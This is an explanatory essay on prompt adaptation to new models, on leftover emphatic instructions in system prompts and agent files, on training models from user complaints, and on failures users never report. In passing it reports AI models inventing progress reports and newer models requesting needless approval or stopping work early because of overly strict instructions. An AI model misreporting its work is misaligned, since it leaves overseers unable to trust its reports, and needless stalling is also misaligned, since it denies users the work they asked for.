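The best measurement of how much such learning helps comes from image generation. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) recruited Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, in December 2023. After exclusions, they had 18,560 prompts from 1,893 people. Each participant saw one of 15 target images, such as a masked woman with a red shopping basket, and wrote at least ten prompts to get an image generator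 to reproduce it. Everyone earned $4, and the top fifth earned another $8. The generator had no memory of earlier prompts, so each prompt had to describe the whole image.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three systems without telling them which:

- DALL-E 2, an older OpenAI image generator.
- DALL-E 3, its successor, with a hidden instruction to leave the participant's prompt alone.
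- DALL-E 3 with OpenAI's default setting, in which GPT-4 silently rewrites each prompt before the image generator receives it.

The hidden instruction was needed because OpenAI offered no way to turn off the rewriting. Although the instruction included the words "DO NOT add any detail", GPT-4 still changed 59% of the prompts, usually by less than it did by default.

The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten images from it and comparing each with the target using CLIP, a neural network that represents an image as a list of numbers. The more closely two lists match, the higher the score, up to a maximum of 1. People using DALL-E 3 without its default prompt rewriting scored 0.0164 higher on average than people using DALL-E 2, a modest difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

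DALL-E 3 users also wrote prompts that were 24% longer than those of DALL-E 2 users, and the gap widened over the ten attempts. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the words in both groups, so the extra length was probably description rather than padding. DALL-E 3 users changed their prompts less between attempts, which suggests they were refining a description that already worked. Their scores rose by about 0.0021 per attempt, compared with 0.0011 for DALL-E 2 users.

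Both groups did worse on their second attempt than on their first. Many people had referred back to their first prompt, as they might in a chat, although the instructions said that the generator would not remember it. By the third attempt, they had mostly stopped. People can evidently drop an unsuitable habit quickly when they see the result next to the picture they wanted.

### Running old prompts on the new model

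DALL-E 3 users had both a better generator and different prompts. To separate the two effects, Jahani and colleagues used a method they call replay, in which they ran the prompts written for each generator on both generators and scored the new images. The table shows the average scores relative to DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2.

| Prompts written by | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
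| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Prompts written by DALL-E 2 users scored 0.0084 higher when run on DALL-E 3 than on DALL-E 2. Since the prompts were the same, this gain came from the model, and it is 51% of the total improvement. The researchers attribute the other 49% to the way people adapted their prompts to DALL-E 3. The adapted prompts did not do significantly better than the old ones when run on DALL-E 2.

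The even split depends on the order of the comparison. If the comparison starts by running the new prompts on the old generator, prompting accounts for only 0.0020, or 12% of the gain, and the generator accounts for the other 88%. Both calculations are valid, and they differ because much of the gain needed both a detailed description and a generator that could follow it. The 49% is best understood as the share of the gain that would have been lost if people had kept writing prompts as they did for DALL-E 2.

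That share is also uncertain. The prompting effect has a p-value of 0.024, which implies a plausible range of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, or from less than a tenth of the total gain to most of it. The estimate of the generator's contribution is much more precise because it comes from running the same prompts on two systems, while the estimate of the prompting effect comes from comparing different people. Prompting accounted for 45% of the gain with another measure of image similarity, and for 56% with standardised scores.

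GPT-4's remaining edits could also have affected the split. If GPT-4 added more to short prompts than to long ones, its edits would have harmed the replayed DALL-E 2 prompts more, and part of the apparent benefit of adaptation would have come from avoiding those edits.

A more basic limit is that no participant switched models during the experiment, so the DALL-E 3 users had no habits formed on DALL-E 2 in the experiment to unlearn. The results show how much prompts suited to DALL-E 3 helped, but not how soon an experienced DALL-E 2 user would start writing them or whether old habits would get in the way.

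Replaying stored prompts on a new model can understate how much it improves on the old one. A developer who tested DALL-E 3 only on prompts from DALL-E 2 users would have measured about half of the improvement that people got in practice. If old prompts contain workarounds that harm the new model's output, the model may also look worse than it would with fresh prompts.

### Can software do the adapting?

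OpenAI's default rewriting did not adapt prompts to the new generator well enough to spare users from learning to do it themselves. People whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote freely scored only 0.0069 above the DALL-E 2 group, so the rewriting erased 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3 (margin of error 40% to 76%). The true loss may be larger, since GPT-4 also changed many prompts in the group it was supposed to leave alone.

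The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning. This is a serious fault when the task is to copy a particular picture, but someone who types "a robot in a garden" with no particular robot in mind might welcome the additions. The result is therefore evidence against rewriting that ignores what the user wants, but not against all automatic help.

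Hidden rewriting could also make it harder to learn how to prompt. If a participant removed a word from her prompt and GPT-4 put it back, she might still see what the word described in the image and conclude that her edit had no effect on the generator.

### Do experienced users adapt better?

Participants did not need special skill to benefit from changing their prompts. Low scorers gained more from the better generator than high scorers did, but the researchers found no clear difference in how much the two groups gained from changing their prompts.

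Experience with AI did not predict success either. Participants who said they often used generative AI tended to score lower than those who used it little, and frequent programmers also scored lower. These are correlations based on self-reports, so they don't show that experience made anyone worse. Heavy users may have scored lower because they brought habits from chatbots, or because they differed in patience or in how carefully they looked at the picture. Developers should not assume that frequent users write the best prompts.

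Jahani and colleagues suggest that text users may adapt in a similar way, but they call for further research on text and programming. Text users may adapt differently because they can correct a chatbot's answer instead of rewriting the whole request, and they usually have no finished example to compare the answer with. The translator can see that a total of zero is wrong, but a formula that misses two hours could look fine, and she would not learn from a failure she hadn't noticed.

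### Does a better model make people write more?

Jahani and colleagues also present a simple mathematical account of how much effort a user should put into a prompt. The quality of the output is

Q = 1 − exp(−θsx)

where θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill and x is the user's effort. Capacity and skill range from just above 0 to 1. Quality is zero without effort and approaches 1 as effort grows, with each extra unit adding less than the one before. Each unit also costs the user k, in time or concentration, so the user tries to make Q − kx as large as possible.

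The best point to stop is where one more unit of effort would add exactly as much quality as it costs, which is when θs·exp(−θsx) = k. Solving for x gives the best effort:

x* = ln(θs/k)/(θs)

This applies when θs is greater than k. Otherwise, even the first unit of effort isn't worth making. Putting x* into the first formula gives a quality of 1 − k/(θs), which always rises as the model improves.

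The best effort also rises with the model's capacity, as the paper states, but only while θs is less than e times k, where e is about 2.72. Differentiating x* shows that effort falls after that. A better model gets more out of each unit of effort, which favors writing more, but it also leaves less room for improvement, which favors stopping sooner. The table gives an example with k = 0.1 and s = 0.5.

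| Model capacity θ | Best effort x* | Resulting quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.70 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 3.67 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 3.34 | 0.78 |

Effort peaks when capacity is about 0.54. Suppose a user upgrades from a model with capacity 0.3 to one with 0.5. Quality rises from 0.33 to 0.49 if she keeps her old effort, and to 0.60 if she adapts by working harder. After an upgrade from 0.5 to 0.9, she adapts by working less, which gives a quality of 0.78 instead of the 0.81 she would get with her old effort. She does this because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the lost quality. By the paper's definition, the contribution of prompting is then negative.

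This is a problem for the paper's predictions about skill, which assume that k is very small. In that case θs is far above e times k, so the formula predicts that people will put in less effort with a better model. However, the participants wrote longer prompts with DALL-E 3. Length is only a rough measure of effort, but with k this small the formula does not explain the main change in behaviour the experiment found. The replay results don't depend on the formula, so they are unaffected.

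The corrected version may better describe recent text models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends shorter prompts than for earlier models, with the prompt describing the desired result and leaving the method to the model. This is advice to developers and doesn't measure what users do, but it fits the part of the curve where a more capable model needs less from the user.

In the formula, extra effort can be wasted but never lowers quality. OpenAI warns, however, that detailed instructions left over from an older model can lower quality by adding noise or making the answers mechanical.

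### Instructions that outlive the failure

Leftover instructions are most likely among standing instructions, which are saved text that a model receives in many conversations without anyone retyping it. Developers put standing instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. In coding tools, they can also be in files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, and in "skills", which are saved guides to particular kinds of task.

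Suppose the translator saves the line "CRITICAL: you MUST ask me which column to use before writing ANY formula." This would have helped with the chatbot that guessed column A. If a newer model no longer guesses but takes the line more literally, it may ask about the column even when she has just named it, or when the formula only adds two numbers.

*Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's current guide for developers, says that Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did. A developer whose older model used a search tool too rarely, for instance, may have written "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." With the newer models, the same line can cause needless searches. Anthropic recommends that developers "soften any aggressive language" and write "Use this tool when..." instead.

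That advice is narrower than a general rule against capitals because it names only those two models, which are no longer Anthropic's latest. According to the guide, developers should treat advice about a named model as measured on that model and retest it before applying it to another. Elsewhere, Anthropic advises cutting back old instructions that push a model to be more thorough, because the Claude 4.6 models already take more initiative.

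OpenAI's prompting advice has changed. A sample prompt from its guide to GPT-5.1, reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1*, begins "You MUST plan extensively before each function call". The prompt was meant to get more careful work from the model in a mode that skips its usual reasoning, so the emphasis was there to prompt planning the model would not otherwise do.

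For GPT-5.5, OpenAI tells developers to "avoid unnecessary absolute rules" and to keep words such as ALWAYS, NEVER and "must" for requirements that have no exceptions, such as safety rules and required parts of the output. For judgement calls, such as whether to search again, OpenAI prefers a rule that says when the model should do so. The objection here is mainly to rules that are worded as absolute but have exceptions. If some questions need a second search, "NEVER search twice" would be a bad instruction even in lower case.

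OpenAI's latest guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, advises developers to reconsider instructions such as "be concise", because GPT-6.2 Astra already writes more concisely than earlier models. An instruction that corrected a long-winded model could make the new one too brief, even though it is calmly worded. The guide has no advice on capitals or absolute words.

Both companies still use emphatic language. A sample prompt for GPT-6.2 states that the final answer "must always be fully self-contained", and one of Anthropic's samples includes "DO NOT use ordered lists" and "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points". Anthropic also gives "NEVER use ellipses" as an example of a weak instruction. Its improved version still contains the word "never" but adds the reason that software will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce an ellipsis. A model given this reason can also avoid other symbols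 the software can't pronounce.

### How good is the evidence for softer prompts?

The companies can test prompts at scale and have an incentive to make their models work well for paying customers. But their guides rarely include enough detail to check the advice, and the figures they publish are more about shortening prompts than softening their wording.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. One deleted rule was to write no comments in code by default. The rule made sense for older models, whose comments were often wrong, but it didn't suit very complex code or users who wanted comments. Anthropic replaced it with an instruction to match the style of the surrounding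 code.

The deletion shows that most of the old prompt was no longer needed for those tests, but not that it was harming the results. The old prompt did take up space and sometimes contradicted users' requests. Anthropic found instructions such as "DO NOT add comments" and "leave documentation as appropriate" in the same request. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but had to reason more because of the conflict.

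OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% and reduced the number of tokens by 41 to 66% in a sample of the company's internal tests of coding agents. OpenAI defines a leaner prompt as one with fewer repeated instructions, fewer examples and simpler tool descriptions, so the gain can't be credited to any one of these changes. The company cautions that results will vary and recommends removing one group of instructions at a time and rerunning the same tests.

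Repeated instructions probably cause some of the problems that appear when the model changes. OpenAI warns that repeating phrases such as "ask first" can make GPT-5.6 request approval for safe actions that the user plainly expects. But Anthropic found that earlier Claude models sometimes needed to be given an instruction more than once. Developers who learned to repeat instructions therefore had a good reason to, even though the habit can cause problems with a newer model.

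Old prompting habits can do more harm as models improve, perhaps because newer models follow bad instructions that earlier models would have partly ignored. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* reports that GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than its predecessors but can also be more sensitive to text in skills and AGENTS.md files. An unclear or conflicting line may make it stop work early, and OpenAI strongly recommends checking those files. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* similarly warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make the output worse.

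Some old precautions are still useful. The same Anthropic guide recommends telling Claude Fable 5 to check its progress reports against actual results, an instruction that nearly eliminated invented reports in the company's tests. For Opus 5, however, Anthropic advises removing older requests that the model check its own work, because it already does so and the extra instruction leads to excessive checking. A user who moves between the two models could need different habits for each.

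None of these guides reports a test that changes only the capitals or the word "CRITICAL". The accuracy experiments with threats and insults measured whether a model answered exam questions correctly, not whether it followed an instruction too often. To test emphasis by replay, researchers could take a real standing instruction written for an old model, make a second version that differs only in emphasis, and run both on the old and new models. They would need to include some tasks where the instruction should apply and some where it should not. Without the second kind, the emphatic version could look better on both models, and the results would miss the needless searches and questions.

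## How do developers turn users' reactions into training data?

To train a model on a complaint, a developer has to find the complaint among many ordinary messages, decide which answer it is about, and turn it into a training example. Researchers have published several ways of doing this since 2024, mostly using the public WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M collections.

Jin and colleagues reproduce a WildChat conversation that illustrates the steps. A user asked ChatGPT for "a 2000 word essay" on how political ideologies influence modern political thinking. ChatGPT wrote about 9,500 characters, probably around 1,500 words. The user replied, "i said 2000 + word". The original request had no plus sign, but the essay was probably too short either way.

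### From a complaint to a training example

Developers first select conversations, dropping any with only one user message because these contain no reaction. Jin and colleagues also removed conversations that were not in English or had more than ten turns. They left out users with fewer than three conversations, because they wanted to learn each person's preferences, and users with more than 100, because many of those were probably programs. They then used a language model to pick out the users who gave meaningful feedback.

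Next, a language model classifies each follow-up message. The essay writer's message is a "correction" in Liu and colleagues' categories and a "re-attempt with feedback" in Jin and colleagues' broader ones.

They gave their classifier the user's first request and the follow-up, but not ChatGPT's answer. It could detect that the user still wanted the same essay and was unhappy with the length, but not whether the essay was too short. The follow-up would have received the same label if the user had miscounted a 2,200-word essay.

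The developer then attaches the reaction to an answer, normally the one just before it. Jin and colleagues were training a Llama model and did not want it to learn from ChatGPT's writing, so they kept the users' messages and had Llama write new answers to go with them. This attached the complaint about length to an essay the user had never seen, which may have been long enough.

The methods differ most in the training example they build. Two early methods come from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) and *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Two newer ones come from *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026). The table shows the training example each method would build from the essay.

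| Method | Training example |
|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | The short essay, marked as a bad answer |
| Shi and colleagues | The short essay as the worse answer, and a new essay by GPT-4 as the better one, written with a note about the user's wishes |
| Jin and colleagues | The short essay as the worse answer, and the model's own revision of it as the better one |
| Peng and colleagues | The short essay with a satisfaction score, probably 2 out of 4 |
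| Kleine Buening and colleagues | The short essay with a separate reward or penalty for each word or part of a word |

In every case, the model trains on the original request, without "i said 2000 + word" in the prompt. The aim is for the next model to write a long enough essay on the first attempt. To test this directly, a developer could ask the old and new models for 2,000-word essays and count the words. The published tests are more general, with both models answering a range of new requests and, usually, another language model judging the answers.

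### How well can a model spot a reaction?

To check their method, Don-Yehiya and colleagues first labelled reactions by hand in 300 LMSYS conversations. Removing offensive and non-English conversations left 223. Of these, 77 contained a total of 101 reactions, only nine of which were positive.

They then gave the same conversations to Mixtral, an open model, with definitions of the five categories that Liu and colleagues later adopted. Mixtral flagged 134 passages. Of these, 58 matched the hand-labelled reactions, and 38 of those also had the right category. Mixtral never labelled praise as a complaint or a complaint as praise.

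Some of the mismatches are debatable. In one conversation, a model explained in general terms how it worked, and the user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this a request for missing information, while the researchers treated it as a new question.

When the researchers asked Mixtral to find and rate signs of satisfaction without giving it the categories, none of the 693 passages it returned matched. Asking it to rate its confidence didn't help either, because it gave the highest score to over 96% of its findings.

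The researchers ran the version with categories on 334,319 LMSYS conversations and extracted 173,859 apparent reactions. If Mixtral was as accurate there as in the test, about 75,000 of these met the researchers' standard for a reaction.

Liu and colleagues made the test harder by labelling every follow-up message in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, and in both collections nearly all messages from the fifth onwards did. These shares are approximate because the paper's totals for labelled messages don't quite agree. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback in the 75 LMSYS conversations, so we can't use them to estimate how common feedback is in LMSYS as a whole.

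On these conversations, GPT-4o-mini with an improved prompt found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were correct. With the older prompt, it found 27%, but 76% of the messages it flagged were correct. A developer who relied on either prompt would miss most of the reactions.

Estimates of how often users give feedback in WildChat vary widely. Peng and colleagues found that 17% of follow-ups expressed negative feedback and 1% positive, while figures from Jin and colleagues imply that about 38% contained guidance or praise.

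Part of the gap comes from how researchers interpret ordinary follow-up questions, since the same message could count against the earlier answer in one dataset and in its favour in another. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a user asked what wearing a hood meant in a particular world, and then how different social classes there saw it. Jin and colleagues count the second question as a re-attempt with feedback, so the first answer becomes the worse one in a training pair. Peng and colleagues treat relevant follow-up questions as "positive engagement", which gives the earlier answer a good score.

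### What did the first training experiments find?

After extracting the reactions, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three small models on about 8,400 answers that users had reacted to positively. A human judge compared each trained model with its original version on 100 requests and preferred the trained one 69 to 81.5% of the time.

That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the original models had learned to continue text but not to chat, so almost any chat data would have helped them. When the researchers trained the largest model on the same number of random LMSYS chats, GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the model trained on praised answers. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the users' praise.

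The researchers also added answers that users had corrected or complained about. They used KTO, a training method that needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer, rather than a pair of answers to the same request. This raised the win rate from 78% to 79%.

To build preference pairs, Shi and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, used GPT-4 to search 148,715 WildChat conversations for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. It found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. GPT-4's labels agreed with human annotators' labels about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, though agreement on dissatisfaction was only moderate.

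GPT-4 then summarised what each user seemed to want and wrote a better answer with that summary in its instructions. Because some users want harmful things, the instructions also included the line "The response should be safe." This produced 20,281 pairs.

No user saw these new answers. When GPT-4 itself judged a sample of 500 pairs, knowing what the user wanted, it preferred the new answer only a little over 70% of the time. The researchers kept all of GPT-4's pairs anyway. In a second version of the dataset, for which smaller models wrote the answers, they removed the pairs that failed this check.

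Training on the GPT-4 pairs raised the length-adjusted win rate of Microsoft's small Phi 3 model from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a judge model compares answers to 805 questions. But Phi 3 reached 32.5% when the researchers trained it on GPT-4's answers to 20,000 ready-made prompts, without any user reactions, so roughly 8 of the 10.6 points could have come from imitating GPT-4. For Qwen 2, training on the ready-made prompts worked slightly better than training on users' conversations when GPT-4 wrote the answers, and worse when Qwen 2 wrote its own.

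### Rewriting an answer to fit the complaint

Jin and colleagues had Llama revise its own answer after reading the user's follow-up. For example, if a user replied "i said 2000 + word" to an essay that was too short, Llama would receive the essay and the reply, then write a longer essay that doesn't mention the complaint. The two essays then form a pair for direct preference optimisation. Llama also receives a short summary of the user's preferences, inferred from their earlier messages using a separate prompt.

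Some users repeat a request without giving the guidance needed to revise the response. These messages make up 4.77% of all user messages in WildChat. Jin and colleagues label them separately and don't build rewrites from them. In one example, a user asked for prompts to generate phone wallpaper, then sent the same request with the word "Best" added. The user was probably disappointed but didn't explain what was wrong.

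Leaving such messages out is sensible, and it also avoids some misreadings. In another message of this kind, a user who had received a list of summer camp themes wrote "give me 20 more", perhaps because he liked the list.

Repeated requests can still affect training indirectly, because they are part of the message history from which the model infers a user's preferences. The paper's second method, which doesn't need a follow-up message from the user, could also use them. In that method, Llama writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model picks the best and worst based on the user's preferences. Neither method treats the repetition itself as evidence that the first answer was bad.

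Training on the rewrites raised Llama's win rate against ChatGPT's original answers from 32.5% to 52.0%. A judge model compared the answers in WildChat conversations that the researchers had held back from training. When the researchers instead trained Llama on answers it had rewritten without seeing the complaint, it won 46.3%, so the complaints accounted for about 6 of the 20 points gained. On AlpacaEval 2, the complaints made almost no difference (35.2% with them and 34.7% without).

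Users' messages suggested the changes, but the method also depends heavily on a filter. A separate reward model of the usual kind scored every rewrite, and the researchers discarded those that scored lower than the original answer, along with pairs that seemed to come from poor prompts. Without the filter, the gain on the WildChat test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5.

Another experiment used simulated users, who pointed out the first wrong step in a mathematical solution without correcting it. Llama's average score on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated complaints were probably more reliable than real ones, because they were based on errors that human annotators had already marked.

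### When the complaint makes training worse

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps when a stronger model writes the new answers. They took requests that had drawn negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini answer each one twice, once from the request alone and once with the old answer and the complaint as well. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate these answers. For comparison, they also trained on new answers to randomly chosen requests and tried KTO on the original answers.

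The table shows the results for Vicuna with WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions written by people for testing, while WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Original answers with good and bad labels (KTO) | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
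| New answers to requests that drew complaints, without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers that used the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Vicuna got its best MT-Bench score and its worst WildBench score when trained on answers that used the complaint, and the WildBench score was below the untrained model's. Across both models and both collections, training on these answers beat training on answers to random requests in three of four cases on MT-Bench, but did worse in all four on WildBench.

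Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which helps with vague questions but hurts when the request is already detailed. Their comparison of pairs of answers to WildChat requests fits this explanation. The answer that used the user's complaint scored higher than the other only 9% of the time when the reward model wasn't shown the complaint, and only 44% of the time when it was.

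If a follow-up adds a new requirement, a good answer to both messages can be a poor answer to the first one alone. GPT-4o-mini may also have kept too much of the old answer, which it was given only in the version with the complaint. The essay example avoids the first problem because the user had asked for about 2,000 words from the start, so a longer essay would be a better answer even to the first message alone.

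These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Jin and colleagues, who filtered their rewrites and trained on both the better and the worse answer. Liu and colleagues trained only on the new answers, without a filter. Together, the studies suggest that complaints can be useful for training, but that adding them indiscriminately can make a model worse.

### Two newer methods

Peng and colleagues used reactions to train a reward model. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, sort WildChat follow-ups into five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction, with neutral as the default when the evidence was weak. They then dropped the neutral cases, which left 186,000 examples, and numbered the remaining levels 1 to 4.

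The reward model estimates the chance that an answer deserves more than a 1, more than a 2 and more than a 3, and the final score is 1 plus the sum of these chances. If the estimates for the short essay were 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05, its score would be 2.25. Unlike scores trained only on paired comparisons, these scores estimate a rating on a fixed scale, so a developer can use them to compare answers to different requests.

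Tone could affect the labels. The translator's "WRONG AGAIN. THE DATES ARE IN COLUMN B!!" might count as an outright rejection (1) or as an error correction (2), even though the formula is equally wrong either way.

The 8-billion-parameter version did worse than several conventional reward models on one standard test, RewardBench, scoring 86.0% against up to 95.1%. It beat the best conventional model, 69.7% to 62.8%, on the hard part of another test, which checks whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to a more polished wrong one. Llama also improved more when the researchers trained it with this model's scores than with those of one conventional reward model. However, correcting the labels on just 572 complaints about justified refusals strongly affected how the reward model scored refusals.

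Kleine Buening and colleagues do without labels and reward models during training. The model first calculates how likely each word of its answer was, given the conversation so far. It then calculates the same probabilities again with the user's next message added to the prompt. The training signal for each word is

log(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

If a word's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.06, the signal is about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that only YES or NO was allowed. The complaint should make the extra words less likely without affecting the probability of YES. In the essay example, the complaint should mainly make the model less likely to stop after 1,500 words.

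An unrelated follow-up should have little effect. When a user asked for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4, the signal was close to zero throughout the email. The researchers chose such examples by hand, so the examples illustrate the idea but don't show how often it works.

Training Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 14,000 WildChat conversations raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on a test of following exact instructions from 83.9% to 85.0%. The conversations came from WildFeedback, so GPT-4 had already selected them because they contained feedback. With a random sample of WildChat, the gains were about half as large, and the score on hard mathematics and coding questions fell slightly. Labelling conversations for feedback therefore still helps, even though the training no longer requires it.

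This method also uses the user's exact words, including any insults. If an insult raises the probability a model assigns to a more apologetic answer, for example, training could make the model apologise more, even when nobody has labelled the message as angry. Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test this.

### What do companies do with reactions?

A company's permission to train on chats doesn't show how it uses a particular kind of reaction. The research papers don't show this either. Researchers at Microsoft and Meta contributed to the papers by Shi and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues, but both papers used WildChat, not conversations from either company's products.

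Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which suggests the next edit while a programmer types. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the company trains the model behind Tab on whether programmers accept its suggestions, and releases new versions to users throughout the day. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

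The post explains the training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance that the user will accept is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

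The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones.

Cursor later applied a similar approach to Composer, its coding agent that carries out whole tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company can turn users' responses into reward signals and release an improved version as often as every five hours. Before each release, it tests that the new version is not significantly worse. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often.

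This comes close to a full feedback loop, but apart from edits, the post doesn't specify which reactions count towards the reward. It mentions the dissatisfied messages only in the test results, so Cursor may use them only to compare versions.

*Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* describes how GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month, tests the most promising ones on a small share of real requests, and records how often users accept or hide a suggestion.

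In chat products, copying an answer is a signal similar to accepting a suggestion, but its absence is harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) assumes that users copy an answer only if they like it and have a reason to act. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia may be satisfied and copy nothing, so a developer who counts every uncopied answer as a failure would mislabel many good ones.

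Software can also detect frustration without using it for training. In 2026, leaked source code for Anthropic's Claude Code reportedly contained a list of words for spotting frustrated users. Even if the report is accurate, it doesn't establish what Anthropic did with the matches. The company might count frustrated messages to compare versions, look for faults in the product, or select conversations for training. Confirming that flagged messages were used for training would require tracing them into a training set.

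A word list would also miss "i said 2000 + word", which contains no swearing but tells the developer exactly what the user wanted.

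## How do users' adaptations distort the data?

Even a perfect complaint detector would miss the failures that nobody complains about. When users adapt to a model's faults, they change what the logs contain, and some of these changes bias a developer's measurements, pushing them consistently in one direction. Collecting more data reduces random noise but doesn't remove this bias.

### A hundred requests

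Here is an invented example. A hundred people each ask a chatbot for something, and the first answer fails 40 of them.

| What happens | Requests |
|---|---|
| The first answer works | 60 |
| It fails and the user complains | 8 |
| It fails and the user rewords the request without comment | 22 |
| It fails and the user leaves | 10 |

A developer who counts only complaints finds a failure rate of 8%, and one who also counts rewordings finds 30%. The true rate is 40%, but counting users' messages can't reveal the other ten failures, because those users left without writing again and look the same in the log as users who got what they needed.

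An undercount of failures can still show whether a chatbot is improving if users always complain about the same share of them. If that share is a fifth, an old version that fails 40 people will draw eight complaints and a new version that fails 30 will draw six, so the developer will correctly see an improvement. But if users expect more of the new version and complain about a third of its failures, it will draw ten complaints and look worse than the old one. Complaints will also fall, even if the model hasn't changed, when users learn to reword their prompts instead of complaining.

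### Failures that users don't report

The most direct way to find silent failures is to ask the users. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that does this. A user submits a ChatGPT conversation, describes its purpose and how it went, and rates it from 1 to 5. In a two-week pilot, 25 students at a university in the northeastern United States supplied 194 usable conversations.

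The average rating was 4.19, and about 80% of the conversations got a 4 or 5. Yet judging by the students' notes and ratings, ChatGPT failed to meet their goal in 45 conversations, or 23%. Only 12 conversations got a 1 or 2, so a developer who looked for low ratings would have found at most 12 of the 45 failures.

One student sent 16 follow-ups and rated the conversation 4 out of 5. In a note, the student described the answers as helpful but not accurate "about 10% of the time", and mentioned wrong facts and citations. Nothing in the transcript suggested a failure, so a developer with only the log would have had to check the facts and citations independently to find the errors.

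Other students lowered their aims. One stopped a long coding session because continuing was too much work. Another got frustrated and "just resorted to simple tasks that I knew chatgpt could do well". That student's later logs would contain easy requests and good answers, so ChatGPT's earlier failure would improve its record.

Students reported failures in 30% of the conversations with at least one follow-up and 12% of those without. Ojewale and colleagues therefore see a long conversation as a sign of difficulty. It is a weak sign, because 70% of the conversations with follow-ups had no reported failure, and about nine of the 45 reported failures came in conversations with only one prompt.

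The pilot shows that failures can be common in conversations with good ratings. The 23% figure is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails, because the students chose which conversations to submit and the researchers had asked for ones worth reflecting on. It also leaves out errors that the students never noticed.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, searched 100,000 English conversations from WildChat for failures that users gave no sign of. Three models tagged each conversation for events such as a user's frustration or an ignored correction. Claude Opus 4.6 then used the tags to decide whether something had gone wrong and whether the user had shown it. It found a failure in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those, the user gave no visible sign of a problem. In 12% the failure was visible, and the rest were mixed.

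Much of this silence comes from conversations with only one user message, where a reaction could not appear. In longer conversations, 50% of the failures were invisible, which is a better estimate of how often users who keep writing say nothing about a failure. The 79% figure is closer to the share of failures a developer would miss by searching the whole collection for complaints.

Both figures rely on a model's classification of failures, which no user confirmed. The most common type of invisible failure was "the walkaway", in which the user abruptly ends the conversation without explanation. People also leave abruptly when they have what they came for, so the model may have classified some successful conversations as failures.

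Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models, including GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The drop in the failure rate is informative, but the continued invisibility isn't, because no user saw the new answers and had a chance to complain.

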